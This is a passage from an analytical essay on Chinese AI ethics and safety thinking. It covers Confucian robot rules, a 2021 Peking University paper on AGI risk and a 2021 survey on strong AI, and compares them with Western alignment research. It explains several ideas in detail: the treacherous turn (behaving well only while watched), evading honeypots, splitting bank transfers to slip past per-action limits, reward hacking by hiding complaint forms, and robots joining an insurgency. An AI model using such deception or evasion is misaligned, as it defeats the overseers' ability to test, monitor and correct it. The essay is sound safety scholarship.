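Wu Tongli thought Liu had reduced Confucian virtues to regulations, turning loyalty into keeping to one's job and reciprocity into a list of prohibitions. As Wu reads Confucian ethics, loyalty, reciprocity and humaneness describe how a person keeps adjusting to a community. Wu also doubted that any system of rules could cover every moral situation. For instance, a rule that a driverless car must always put its passenger first makes no allowance for a pedestrian who is pregnant or a child.

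Fang Xudong objected that putting role first could make a robot morally indifferent, citing Mencius's example of a child about to fall into a well. The objection is strong. Under Liu's rules, a robot gardener has no duty to rescue a toddler from a pond, since rescue is not its role. The rule of humaneness doesn't help, because Liu limits assistance to what somebody has explicitly asked for, and a toddler is unlikely to have asked. The rules don't forbid the rescue, but only the later rule on flexibility might require it. That rule tells a robot to do whatever is most appropriate, which leaves the robot to answer the question its designers faced.

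Immoral roles cause more trouble for Liu's rules than narrow ones. Suppose a factory owner assigns a robot to keep the doors locked so that workers can't leave during a shift. The first rule requires the robot to guard the doors, but the last requires it to refuse immoral projects. Liu puts the role above the duty to help people but doesn't say whether the role also overrides the duty to refuse. If it does, the robot will keep the workers locked in. If not, the role no longer comes first, and the robot has to judge whether its employer's orders are moral.

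Liu wrote that people might rank radical injustice as worse than physical harm, so robots with the right roles and preferences could conceivably join an insurgency against it. Elsewhere in the same chapter, she says the rule of reciprocity would stop robots from intentionally sacrificing anyone for a greater good, which a robot in an insurgency would find hard to avoid.

Confucian tradition offers a better response to bad orders than obedience or revolt, which is to object openly and accept being replaced. Confucius described loyalty to a ruler as offering honest counsel, and he praised Ziwen, a prime minister who lost office three times without resentment and briefed his successor each time. A machine that behaved this way would be much easier to control than one that judged for itself when to rebel. Liu cites both passages to explain what loyalty means, but her first rule includes only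 the duty to fulfil the role.

That still leaves the machine's owner to choose its role. Communities have argued for centuries over the duties of parents, teachers and friends, whereas a product manager may decide a robot's duties. The problem is worse for general-purpose chatbots, because users can make the same system a tutor and then, an hour later, a therapist. Liu's first rule depends on the machine having a narrow, stable job, much as Chen Xiaoping's closure criterion depends on a bounded setting.

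### From rules to virtue

Liu accepted that robots lack the moral feelings Mencius considered innate. She proposed giving them built-in traits and a large databank of virtuous people's actions, from which the robots would learn to handle new cases. If the resulting behaviour was good enough, she would count them as artificial moral agents. Fu Changzhen, another scholar Hou covers, disagreed because he thought a robot's emotions are only reactions to situations, and that moral responsibility grows out of natural feeling for others.

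Liu's standard is enough for many purposes. A robot does not need to feel compassion to turn a patient in bed every two hours. The difference between acting well and having good motives starts to matter in cases unlike any in the databank, because a record of good conduct mostly leaves out the reasons for it. For example, a devoted niece and a niece hoping for an inheritance may both bring soup every Sunday. A machine that learned from their visits would learn to bring soup, but nobody could tell whether it would continue once there was no inheritance to gain.

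Confucians thought people closed this gap through long practice. Confucius said that he set his heart on learning at fifteen but could not follow his heart without overstepping until he was seventy. Engineers can also correct a machine many times, but they still have to infer from its behaviour whether it has acquired a concern for people or only learned to pass tests. In *A Fundamental Difference between Virtuous Humans and Virtuous Robotic AI Systems* (2025), Li Chenyang accepts that robots can exhibit virtue but holds that they remain fundamentally different from virtuous people, partly because designers make them for specific functions.

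Liu wanted robots to be morally better than people because she expected them to become far more intelligent and feared what they might do if they were not also more moral. If moral standing rises with moral attainment, as Li's account of graded love suggests, such robots would eventually have a claim to rank above people. To build them, people would also have to recognise conduct better than their own, and a databank of human behaviour would contain few examples of it.

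## Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues, 2021: countermeasures to the risks of AGI

In 2021, seven computer scientists at Peking University published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a technical paper on how to keep AGI from harming people. The last two names on it are those of senior figures, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen. Huang led BAAI and had argued in 2018 that research could not stop at narrow AI. Gao, a specialist in video compression, had lectured the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in October 2018. The team wrote the paper for a project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government on technology. According to the journal's page, the paper arrived on 7 April 2021 and appeared online on 1 June.

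In the Chinese text, Liu, Zhang and colleagues use both *qiang rengong zhineng* and the English abbreviation "AGI" for a single system that can handle every kind of intelligent behaviour. They add that the concept emphasises consciousness, and they imagine a "machine with a soul". Their definition combines the two senses of strong AI, and many of the paper's problems come from switching between them. Like Zhou Zhihua, they thought that better algorithms for weak AI would never produce AGI. They expected it to come from brain-like machines, based on detailed studies of the brain that they thought possible within 20 years.

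They gave Zhou's case against strong AI and Huang's reply half a sentence each and did not say which was right. But elsewhere they described AGI as a machine that people want and are already creating, so the paper is about how to build it safely.

### Three sources of risk

The first source of risk is models that nobody can explain. If a brain-like machine diagnoses a patient, doctors can estimate from past cases how often it is right, but they can't tell which facts about this patient led to the diagnosis. The machine might have relied on a shadow in the lung or on a label that one hospital's scanner prints on every image. Brain-like machines carry signals as spikes, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues did not know whether certain patterns of noise could change a machine's answer. If so, an attacker could exploit them.

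The second source of risk is unreliable algorithms and hardware. The team's examples are a European rocket lost because a number was too large for its computer, and a Wall Street "flash crash" that the team blamed on a false assumption. The rocket is evidently Ariane 5, which destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch in 1996, after its guidance software tried to store a number above the maximum of 32,767. Neither case involved a machine with its own goals, and ordinary engineering can prevent both kinds of failure.

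The third source is "uncontrollable autonomous consciousness". The team reasoned that people can control the first version of an AGI, but that the AGI may then design the rules of its own evolution far more efficiently than people could, and improve itself beyond their understanding. Conscious machines could also pool their knowledge and gradually take over human activities. The law would have to decide whether such a machine was a person or somebody's property.

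Zhou and Zhao had also traced the danger to consciousness, and the same objection applies here. Only the legal question depends on consciousness, so the heading emphasizes the part of the problem that is hardest to measure and least important for control.

### Ability, motive and behaviour

The team proposed assessing an AGI's ability, motive and behaviour. For ability, they used a metaphor from the roboticist Hans Moravec, which they found in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. Human skills form a landscape in which height represents difficulty for computers, and a rising sea covers whatever computers can already do. The critical point comes when the water reaches AI design, because machines can then take over the research. The metaphor helps explain why progress might suddenly speed up, but it doesn't provide a way to measure an AI's current ability. The paper includes no test, score or threshold for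 any of the three dimensions.

The passage on motive discusses human motives, such as arms races and the unequal sharing of wealth, before the machine's. In the passage on behaviour, Liu, Zhang and colleagues compare people to a principal who delegates work to an agent. They argue that because an AGI can devise its own strategies, people cannot infer how reliable it will be later from monitoring its behaviour in early tests.

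This comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, distinguishes the familiar problem of getting employees to carry out a sponsor's wishes from the new problem of getting an AI to carry out its developers' wishes. An employer can watch a new accountant for six months and then trust her with more money. Bostrom thought this method would fail with a superintelligence because of what he called the treacherous turn.

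Suppose an AI has goals that conflict with its makers' goals. While it is weak, it has a reason to cooperate, because its makers would retrain it or switch it off if they noticed the conflict. As it becomes more capable, it gets better at cooperating, so its record improves. Once it is too strong to stop, it no longer has that reason, and it acts on its own goals without warning.

In a hypothetical example, a system with a fault that appears in 1% of tests would pass 1,000 tests in a row only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a clean record is excellent evidence against that fault. But a system that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them would pass every time, just as a trustworthy one would. If engineers had thought before testing that there was a 10% chance their system was of this kind and a 90% chance it was trustworthy, a clean record should not change those estimates.

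Bostrom also described a turn that needs no deception. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy gives good advice and earns money until it becomes able to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Its goal stays the same throughout, but earlier tests could not have revealed the problem because the AI did not yet have that option.

Neither version of the turn requires AI to be conscious, but the Peking University team placed it at the point where AI surpasses people in every ability and is conscious like them. They also wrote that there is no need to worry about harm while AI is weak enough to control. If Bostrom is right, engineers should worry then, because it is their last chance to find the conflict and correct it.

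The claim about testing doesn't apply to a system that can't distinguish a test from real use, and testers can try to hide the test from a smarter one. *Superintelligence 13* mentions "honey pots", which tempt an undesirable AI into revealing itself. One example would be a fake internet connection that triggers a shutdown when the AI tries to use it. The method works until the AI learns to suspect convenient opportunities.

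### Looking inside the machine

If behaviour is poor evidence, researchers need to examine the mechanisms that produce it, so the team's first countermeasure was better theory. They recommended using neuroscience to design models, mathematics to explain deep learning, and meta-learning to build AGI. In meta-learning, a system learns how to learn. After practising on nine board games, for example, it might learn a tenth from a handful of matches instead of thousands.

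Liu, Zhang and colleagues hoped that imitating human learning would make models easier to interpret and help AGI "produce autonomous consciousness" (*zizhu yishi*) as people do. A few pages earlier, they had used the same term for their third source of risk, so they were recommending research towards one of the dangers they had listed.

Logogram suggests a charitable reading in which "consciousness" here means whatever allows people to learn quickly from few examples, while elsewhere it means something like a machine's awareness of its situation and its scheming against human control. The Chinese text puts the phrase in quotation marks, which gives this reading some support. But a machine that learns quickly from few examples would also be better at understanding its situation, so separating the two meanings doesn't remove the conflict.

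Logogram also doubts the claim about interpretability, because a general learning mechanism may be more abstract than a specialised skill, and so harder to understand. The paper offers no evidence for the opposite view. In the conclusion, the team wanted AGI to protect privacy by serving people passively and not learning on its own initiative, which would be an odd restriction on a system designed to learn how to learn.

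### Checking one action at a time

The most specific technical proposal concerns a system with two learned networks. A value network, trained during meta-learning, guides an action network, which decides what to do. Liu, Zhang and colleagues thought the value network's reasoning would be very hard to restrict, because the algorithm is complex and nobody can fully control the data. They therefore proposed adding explicit rules to the action network so that every "atomic action" (each separate step) would conform to the right values.

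Suppose a company lets an AGI manage its bank account, with a rule that blocks any single transfer above 10,000 yuan. The AGI could still send 100,000 yuan to an outside account in ten transfers of 10,000 yuan. Each transfer complies with the rule, but the harm comes from the total, which the rule doesn't limit.

The obvious repair is a second limit, say 20,000 yuan a day:

| What the AGI does | Limit per transfer: 10,000 | Limit per day: 20,000 |
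|---|---|---|
| Steals 100,000 in one transfer | Blocked | Blocked |
| Steals 100,000 in ten transfers within an hour | Allowed | Blocked after two |
| Steals 100,000 in ten transfers, one a day | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pays ten employees 10,000 each within an hour | Allowed | Blocked after two |

The daily limit stops a thief who takes a large sum at once, but not one who takes small sums over many days, and it leaves eight employees without wages. Engineers could add a list of approved payees, but the AGI might add its own account or persuade a clerk to do it. Banks face the same problem with human customers. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is itself a crime. Proving that crime requires evidence of the customer's intent, which the amounts alone don't provide.

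Besides rules for single actions, the team wanted to monitor the AGI's behaviour over time and interrupt the AGI if a series of actions showed the wrong values. For this they turned to trusted computing, which they called a computer's "immune system". Trusted computing ordinarily checks that a machine is running the intended software, for instance by comparing a digital fingerprint of the program with a stored one. This works because engineers have a correct copy to compare against, but they have none for a sequence of decisions. To tell whether ten transfers are theft or payroll, the monitor would have to identify what the transfers are for, which is close to the problem that led the team to avoid the value network.

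Monitoring sequences is still better than checking individual steps. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, also proposes regulating sequences of autonomous actions rather than the amount of computing a system uses. It concerns agents whose long-term planning could lead to human extinction. A bank can sometimes get its money back, but extinction can't be reversed, so the monitor would have to recognise the pattern before the last step.

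This reliance on behaviour only partly contradicts the team's warning that early behaviour proves little. A rule can block an action that no test revealed, but only if somebody thinks to prohibit that kind of action. A rule on transfers, for example, would not stop an AGI from using a series of individually harmless sentences to persuade the finance director to send the money.

### Standards and ordinary failures

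The team also recommended standardising model designs, training methods, datasets and safety guarantees. They called standard safety guarantees the strongest protection against risk, but did not propose a particular standard. Much of their argument for standardising model designs and training methods was about speed. If everyone used the same building blocks, chip makers could design hardware to run them faster, as the American company Nvidia had done with its software for image recognition. Common training methods would make results easier to reproduce, which would help safety researchers check one another's work. These methods would also help laboratories reach AGI sooner, a drawback the team did not consider.

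The advice on AI in use begins with human mistakes and misuse. People who detect faked videos need to stay technically ahead of those who make them, helped by legislation and training for journalists. Developers should check components from outside suppliers for malicious code. Designers of cars, medical systems and factories should put safety first. Liu, Zhang and colleagues mention aircraft accidents in which an automatic system was wrong and the crew could not take over. They may have had in mind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which software acting on faulty sensor data repeatedly pushed the nose down.

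### Four ways to choose motives

Pilots can take back control from a machine only if the machine allows it. For a superintelligence, the team wanted a stronger safeguard, a spontaneous wish not to harm people. They took four methods of producing this wish from Bostrom.

*Direct specification* means writing the motive down, either as rules or as an outcome to aim for. Asimov's first law, that a robot may not injure a human being, is a rule. The team asked how to define "harm" and "human", how to weigh one injury against another, and why the law leaves out animals and digital minds. They thought it unlikely that anyone could, under current conditions, write detailed rules for every situation and get them right the first time. Specifying an outcome is no easier, because a machine whose goal is to keep people smiling could either make them happy or stimulate their facial muscles.

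The second way is *domesticity*, which gives the AI modest goals. A machine whose only goal is to answer questions has less reason to interfere with the world than one whose goal is to end poverty. The paper's Chinese term, *xunhua*, usually means taming an animal. This is slightly misleading, because a tamer works on a creature that already has its own drives, whereas Bostrom's designer tries to avoid giving the AI ambitious goals at all.

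Modest goals are harder to specify than they look. In Bostrom's example, an AI has to make exactly one million paperclips. When it finishes, it is perhaps 99.9% sure of the number. Counting again would raise this to 99.99%, and building more computers to check its memory would raise it further. If the AI cares only about being right about the number, it would use any amount of other people's steel and electricity for each small gain in certainty. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence 14*, the guide to this part of the book, was surprised that Bostrom still expected this method, which he calls domesticity, to be easier than specifying values directly. The Peking University team described the method in one sentence and did not mention this difficulty.

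*Augmentation* starts with an agent whose motives are already good and makes it more intelligent. The team noted the main weakness, that a large increase in intelligence might change or destroy those motives. According to *Superintelligence 14*, the method suits a copy of a particular human brain, which would probably start with human desires, but not a machine built from scratch.

Huang's brain-like machine falls between these cases. It would copy the brain's general structure and learn from its own experience, so it would not inherit any particular person's kindness. Another reader of the guide described "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates the brain whether or not anyone understands the result, as the kind Bostrom fears most. The team cited Bostrom's book repeatedly without mentioning his reservations about the route they recommended.

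With *indirect normativity*, people specify a procedure for working out the AI's norms, such as finding out what they would want after long reflection, and the AI carries it out and adopts the result. This spares people from listing their values, but an error in the procedure could be as serious as an error in the list. Somebody must also decide whose wishes count and how to combine them when they conflict. The team explained the basic idea but did not discuss these choices or say which of the four methods they preferred.

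### Three ways to load values

The team wrote that motive selection leaves a practical problem, because an AI may face an endless variety of situations and people can't watch its motives all the time. They therefore turned to value loading. Nobody can write a table that covers every situation, so the values have to take a more abstract form, such as formulas or rules.

Their first suggestion is evolutionary search. A program generates rules at random, scores them with an evaluation function, discards the low scorers and repeats the process with variations on the rest. For example, a hotel might use this method to find rules for a robot receptionist, with fewer complaints earning a higher score. Suppose one rule tells the robot to fix whatever the guest is unhappy about, and complaints fall from 40 a week to 15. If another rule tells it to hide the complaint forms and complaints fall to zero,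 the search keeps that rule instead.

The hotel could avoid this with a better evaluation function, but a function that scored every rule correctly would already contain the values the search was supposed to find. Bostrom raised this objection and added that evolving human-like minds might cause great suffering to the minds it discarded. Liu, Zhang and colleagues called evolutionary algorithms a possibly feasible route and left out both objections.

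The second suggestion is reinforcement learning. They wrote that an agent could accumulate values while it learned to maximise its total reward. Bostrom had argued the opposite, that such an agent becomes better at estimating which situations lead to reward, but its final goal remains the reward. For example, a hotel receptionist robot rewarded for each week without a written complaint might learn to be polite, then stop being polite once it found that it could prevent complaints by hiding the forms.

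Whole-brain emulation is the third possibility. The team thought that people acquire values through a genetic mechanism that evolved over a very long time and fits the human brain, so only an emulation of the brain could reproduce it. Engineers would have to scan a brain in great detail, turn the scan into a working model and run the model on a computer. Doing this precisely enough would require high-throughput microscopes and supercomputers. Even a perfect copy would have one person's values, including that person's grudges, and no experience of having a superintelligence's power.

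Logogram finds this passage incoherent, more like "a ramble of some related thoughts" than a research plan, because it begins by calling evolutionary algorithms feasible and ends by limiting the imitation of human values to emulation. That is a fair judgement, and Bostrom's book explains how the passage came about. *Superintelligence 20*, the guide to the chapter on value loading, lists his options in order: explicit representation, evolutionary selection, reinforcement learning, and acquiring values as humans appear to do. The paper follows the same order. Bostrom explained what was wrong with each option, but the team kept most of the options and dropped most of the objections, so the second half of the passage seems to contradict the first.

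They also left out value learning, which Bostrom discussed later in the same chapter. In this method, a machine works out from evidence what people value. It is the closest of Bostrom's methods to Zhu Song-Chun's experiments with chairs and shirts, so a Chinese engineer could have started from existing work.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, disagreed that value loading is so hard. He argued that an AI able to manipulate people would need a good understanding of their morals, and he saw no great technical difficulty in making it follow them. He suggested naming some admirable people who are now dead, so that the AI can't change their minds, and telling it to do nothing they would have seriously disapproved of. This would help specify the values, but it assumes that the AI will obey the instruction, and an AI could understand people's morals without following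 them.

### What the team read

The paper's 23 references include *Life 3.0*, four of Huang's own publications and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which is cited five times. The paper also borrows from Bostrom without a reference in its comparison with principals and agents, which follows him closely. The list has no Confucian source and nothing by Zhao Tingyang or Zeng Yi, although Zeng directed the ethics centre at the academy Huang led.

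The list also includes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on practical ways learning systems can go wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues credit it to "the OpenAI team", but only one of its six authors worked there at the time. Three were at Google, and the other two were at Stanford and Berkeley. Liu, Zhang and colleagues then report that the US government went on to set up an "AI *anquan* commission". This was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose main concerns were defence and competition with rivals such as China. Because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", a Chinese reader could easily take the commission for a response to the research.

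The team stated the danger more strongly than Bostrom, their source. Bostrom introduced his chapter on control with a condition, "if we suspect" that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe. The Chinese paper, published in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, concludes that the default result is "necessarily" a disaster. Even so, the team recommended designing a controlled intelligence explosion, whose results would stay within limits people could accept, rather than advising against one.

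Huang, Gao and their colleagues wrote that Chinese universities and companies concentrated on developing AI and rarely paid attention to the value of AGI safety or the need for it, so China lagged behind the international frontier. This was an unusual admission in a project meant to guide national strategy, and Huang and Gao were well placed to judge. They called for shared research across borders, with a 2018 declaration by 25 European countries as a model, and for training more specialists, particularly in China.

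The gap in technical work has probably not closed. A commenter on Logogram's essay searched a map of scientific literature and found only eight clusters of AI safety research in which Chinese institutions had a share above 10%. Those the commenter described are mostly about attacks on models, explainability and safe reinforcement learning. Philosophers and lawyers have taken up the subject more readily. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues at Fudan University published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"), with advisers from CASS, Peking University and several other institutions.

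## The 2021 survey on strong AI in China

From 18 May to 14 July 2021, Zeng Yi and Sun Kang, a researcher at a centre for long-term AI that Zeng had founded, ran a survey on whether anyone should build strong AI. The Peking University paper on the risks of AGI went online two weeks into the survey, on 1 June. The survey drew 1,032 valid responses, and Zeng and Sun published the results in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Most respondents wanted strong AI, most thought it endangered human existence, and most thought it could live in harmony with people.

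Zeng and Sun defined strong AI by ability, and their term covers both AGI and superintelligence. The definition doesn't mention consciousness, but some respondents argued that strong AI is impossible because machines cannot have consciousness or emotions.

### Who answered

The survey had 13 questions, which anyone with the link could answer anonymously on a phone or computer. The research team shared the link on WeChat. BAAI and three learned societies, for computing, AI and automation, also invited prominent experts. Huang Tiejun, who had defended research on strong AI in 2018, joined the early discussions and helped the team contact these organisations.

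About 29% of the respondents were AI scholars or developers, 27% worked in other natural sciences, 5% were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and 38% had other occupations. Sixty-three respondents held academic honours, such as a fellowship of one of the societies.

| | All respondents | Respondents with honours |
|---|---|---|
| People should develop strong AI | 77.13% | 79.03% (49 of 62) |
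| Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68.41% | 72.13% (44 of 61) |
| Strong AI can coexist in harmony with humans | 68.99% | 69.35% (43 of 62) |
| Humans are willing to coexist in harmony with it | 68.51% | 75.81% (47 of 62) |

The head counts in the table are calculated from the percentages, which fit 62 or 61 people better than 63. In a later passage, Zeng and Sun also swap the two harmony figures for all respondents, but this hardly matters because the figures differ by only five people.

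### What the sample can support

The sample was not random. People who find strong AI exciting were probably more likely to open the link and pass it on. Suppose 60% of a population favours strong AI and supporters are twice as likely to answer as opponents. Three supporters would then answer for every opponent, and the survey would find 75% in favour. Collecting 100,000 answers in the same way would not correct the error.

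Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, show how much survey results can depend on who answers. In 2012 and 2013, they put the same questions to four groups. People at AGI conferences in Oxford gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%, while members of the Greek AI association gave it 6%. The response rate was 65% in the AGI group and 10% in the Greek group. Zeng and Sun could not calculate a response rate because they used an open link and could not know how many people saw it without responding.

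Even a random sample would leave the honoured respondents' answers very uncertain. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p among n people is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Of the 61 people in the honoured group, 72.13% saw an existential risk, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The group's answers on risk and development differed from those of the whole sample by less than four points. These differences would have almost disappeared if two people had answered differently on risk and one on development. Zeng and Sun call the group's view of human willingness to coexist "clearly higher" than average, but that gap amounts to four people.

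Humanities and social science scholars were the least enthusiastic group, with 63.64% (35 of 55) in favour of developing strong AI. Zeng and Sun read this as greater concern about ethics and safety. Seven more supporters would have brought the group close to the average. The group's margin of error would be about 13 points, roughly the size of the gap, so the difference may be real. But singling out the lowest of five groups after seeing the results makes a chance gap look more meaningful than it is.

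### Wanting it, fearing it and living with it

Zeng and Sun did not publish a table showing how the same people answered different questions, so the number who held all three views is unknown. Of the 1,032 respondents, 796 favoured development and 706 saw an existential risk, so at least 470 (46%) must have held both views. Using the smaller harmony figure of 707 people, the share who held all three views could be anywhere from 14% (145 people) to 68%.

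A person could hold all three without contradiction. The risk question called for a yes or no, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 2% and someone who put it at 60% could both have said yes. Earlier surveys had asked for probabilities. Müller and Bostrom's respondents put the chance of existential catastrophe at 18% on average and that of a good or extremely good outcome at 52%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers and found a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. Many of those researchers might have answered yes to Zeng and Sun's question, so the Chinese figure of 68% is no evidence that Chinese respondents were more worried.

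The harmony question concerned what strong AI *can* do, so a respondent could consider harmony possible and still think strong AI might cause serious harm. The question about development did not specify conditions, so a respondent who wanted strong AI next year would have given the same answer as one who wanted it only after 50 years of safety research.

The wording may also have led more people to answer "yes". People tend to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question proposes, and Zeng and Sun phrased all of these questions in a way that invited a "yes". "Harmony", the central idea of Zeng's own theory, is also hard to oppose. Zeng and Sun could have tested for the effect of the wording by asking half the respondents whether strong AI and humans were bound to come into conflict.

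Respondents seem to have interpreted even the simplest question differently. Slightly more than 76% of the AI scholars and developers said that strong AI was achievable, but about 88% of the same group chose a date for its arrival, counting "after 2120" as a date. Roughly one in nine must therefore have said it was not achievable and still chosen a date. Some who answered "no" explained that *current* technology could not achieve it, which is consistent with expecting it later. Others cited risk and ethics, which are reasons not to build strong AI but don't make it impossible.

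Zeng and Sun also asked open questions about the risks and benefits of strong AI. The most common worry was that it would be uncontrollable, and many respondents mentioned unemployment and inequality. Some feared that it would compete with people for resources or attack those who did not share its ideology. On benefits, 73% of respondents named at least one, most often higher productivity. Another 4% saw none or doubted that they outweighed the harm, and 23% left the question blank.

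Zeng and Sun concluded that preventing strong AI would go against the majority's view. This overstates the result, because they never offered respondents the option of a pause or a ban until strong AI was shown to be safe. They also recommended starting work on the ethics of strong AI now, because the solutions may not be ready when it arrives. That recommendation does not depend on the survey percentages.

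A later survey published by the Jamestown Foundation asked students at elite Chinese universities directly about the balance of good and harm. It found that 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 7.5% thought the harms could outweigh the benefits. This result is easier to interpret than Zeng and Sun's three majorities, though the students were judging AI in general.

### Did Chinese respondents expect strong AI later?

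The most popular date in the Chinese survey was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun thought this showed "some delay" compared with surveys abroad. They relied on Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Walsh had asked 200 AI experts and 101 robotics experts to name the years by which there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a computer would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median year for a 90% chance was 2109 among the AI experts and 2118 among the robotics experts. Zeng and Sun compared these years with their own finding that 89.08% of respondents chose a date up to and including "after 2120".

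Walsh's 90% is how confident each expert was, whereas Zeng and Sun's 89% is the share of people who gave any date. That share can't be used to work out the year for a 90% chance. Suppose six out of ten people choose 2050, three choose "after 2120" and one chooses "never". Then 90% have chosen a date. If Walsh had questioned the same ten, the six might each have given 2090 as the year for a 90% chance, and the median would have been 2090.

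The popular choice of 2050 is closer to an answer to Walsh's question about a 50% chance, for which the medians were 2061 and 2065. Müller and Bostrom's median for a 50% chance was 2040. On this rough comparison, the Chinese respondents gave earlier dates than Walsh's experts, even though Zeng and Sun had set a harder target, a machine that can do *all* human tasks.

But the wording of a question can shift the answer by more than these gaps. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), some researchers named the year by which human-level AI had a given chance of arriving, and others gave its chance of arriving by a given year. The chance reached 50% after 17 years in the first group's answers and after 34 years in the second group's.

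Surveys that asked people from different countries the same questions are more reliable here, and in them researchers educated in China or elsewhere in Asia expected advanced AI sooner than others did, not later. Grace and colleagues found in 2016 that researchers with a first degree from China expected machines to outperform people at every task in 28 years, compared with 76 years for those educated in the United States. In the later survey, researchers educated in Asia still expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than other researchers did. Many of these researchers had left Asia, and all had published at international conferences, so they don't represent Chinese scientists as a whole.

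Zeng and Sun's claim that Chinese and foreign experts hold similar views also rests on a loose comparison. They compared the share of AI scholars and developers who thought strong AI was achievable with a 2016 poll by the American computer scientist Oren Etzioni, in which 75% of 80 leading AI researchers expected superintelligence at some point. Walsh reports that Etzioni offered only four answers and that 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years", which could mean 2045 or 2500.

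### The forecasts of 2026

Zeng and Sun also asked the honoured respondents which animal's level of autonomous intelligence AI could reach by 2030, where "autonomous" meant able to adapt to challenges in its surroundings. Thirteen of the 62 chose the fruit fly, ten chose the rat and three chose the human. Seventeen thought autonomous AI would not arrive by 2030.

This scale works less well now because AI is better than a rat at some tasks and worse at others, so it doesn't rank above or below the rat in general. A language model can write a working program, which no rat can do, but a rat copes with an unfamiliar cellar better than most robots.

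*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that experts surveyed in April and May 2026 still gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, the year that Chinese respondents to the 2021 survey had chosen most often. That date assumed that AGI would arrive before 2100, which the experts thought 80% likely, and their definition of AGI excluded physical work. The experts may also have been too cautious about progress. Their median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

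Several forecasters moved to much earlier dates that autumn. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, mainly because of new evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Others were slower to move. The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

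All of these dates are earlier than 2050, though the definitions differ. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert forecasts had moved substantially closer over the previous five years, regardless of method, and that the exact dates depended heavily on the definition.

Physical tasks account for part of that difference. In 2016, Grace and colleagues' respondents thought robots would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee in about six years, but that AI would need 43 years to prove publishable theorems routinely. Mathematics came first instead. AI had already transformed it when Patel wrote *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), while Erdil was still predicting robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed for 2027. Strong AI in Zeng and Sun's sense has to do both,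 so its date depends on the last skill AI acquires. A respondent who chose 2050 in 2021 could therefore have been far too cautious about mathematics and still turn out to be roughly right about strong AI.

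## Control, value loading and long-term risk: the Chinese cases beside Western alignment research

In the 2021 survey, respondents' most common worry about strong AI was that it would be uncontrollable. Alignment researchers in the United States and Britain shared this worry, and between 2014 and 2021 they turned parts of it into mathematical problems and small experiments. Their work overlaps most with the Chinese cases on how a machine could learn what people want, and least on what obligations people might have to machines.

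### From *Superintelligence* to *Human Compatible*

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated restraints on a powerful AI as a short-term measure, because people would eventually have to choose its goals. The reading guide *Superintelligence 20* explains why that choice is hard to time. A machine may at first be too simple to represent an idea such as justice, but once it is superintelligent it may resist any change to its goals. Bostrom considered giving a machine temporary goals and replacing them once it had learned enough to understand human values. This method of value loading depends on control, because the machine would have to permit the replacement.

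Bostrom was writing about machines that nobody had built. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative, so in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* they wrote about an office cleaning robot. They asked how engineers could stop the robot from knocking over a vase to save time, disabling its own vision so that it finds no mess, or sticking a wet mop in an electrical outlet as an experiment. They also asked how to supervise it when people can't check every decision, and how to keep it safe when it moves from an office to a factory. Simple remedies can backfire, because a robot that loses points for every change to the room will leave the vase alone but will also try to stop other people from changing anything.

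In the same month, June 2016, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley published a mathematical definition of value alignment in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what determines it. Researchers now call these assistance games.

In 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two video clips they preferred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) showed that this could work with modern neural networks. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examined how a system might learn a different goal from the one its training rewards.

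Russell brought the Berkeley work to a general audience in *Human Compatible* (2019). The book's three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, are that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain about what they are, and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. The principles left open whose preferences or values a machine should follow. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, took up that question in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020).

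The Chinese cases dealt with many of the same questions but often answered them differently:

| Question | Chinese cases | Western works |
|---|---|---|
| How can people keep control? | A right to halt the machine, limits on its actions, fenced settings, a self-destruct device | Make the machine unsure of its goal, so that it has a reason to accept the off switch |
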